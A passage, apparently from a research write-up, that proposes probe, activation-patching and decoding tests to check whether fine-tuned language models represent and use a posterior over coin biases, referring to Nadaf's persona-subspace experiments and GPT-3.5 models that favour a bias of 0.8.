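To test whether the model represents the posterior, researchers would train a probe on some of the coins and test it on the rest. The probe would read the posterior from the activations at a coin's name, in a prompt that contains no flips. If they apply the same probe at intervals during training, each batch should change the log-odds it reads by the log-likelihood ratio of the flips in that batch. Nadaf did not compare the model's position along his persona subspace with a calculated posterior, so the subspace has not passed a test like this.

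To test whether the model uses its representation of the bias, experimenters would copy the activations for a coin to which the model assigns a bias of 0.8 into a prompt about a coin with a bias of 0.7. Every answer that depends on the bias should then change to match 0.8, including predictions of single flips, choices between bets and written estimates. Nadaf's injection experiment is a test of this kind, though for a persona whose correct probability nobody knows.

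The last test would calculate answers for each coin by putting its decoded posterior into the mixture formula, with components measured by stating the bias in a prompt to the original model. If these answers were much better than the fine-tuned model's own, the posterior would be good and the fault would lie in how the model used it. If they were equally poor and the probe was reliable, the fault would lie in how fine-tuning formed the posterior. The test would show which of these two possible faults made the GPT-3.5 models prefer 0.8 for every coin.
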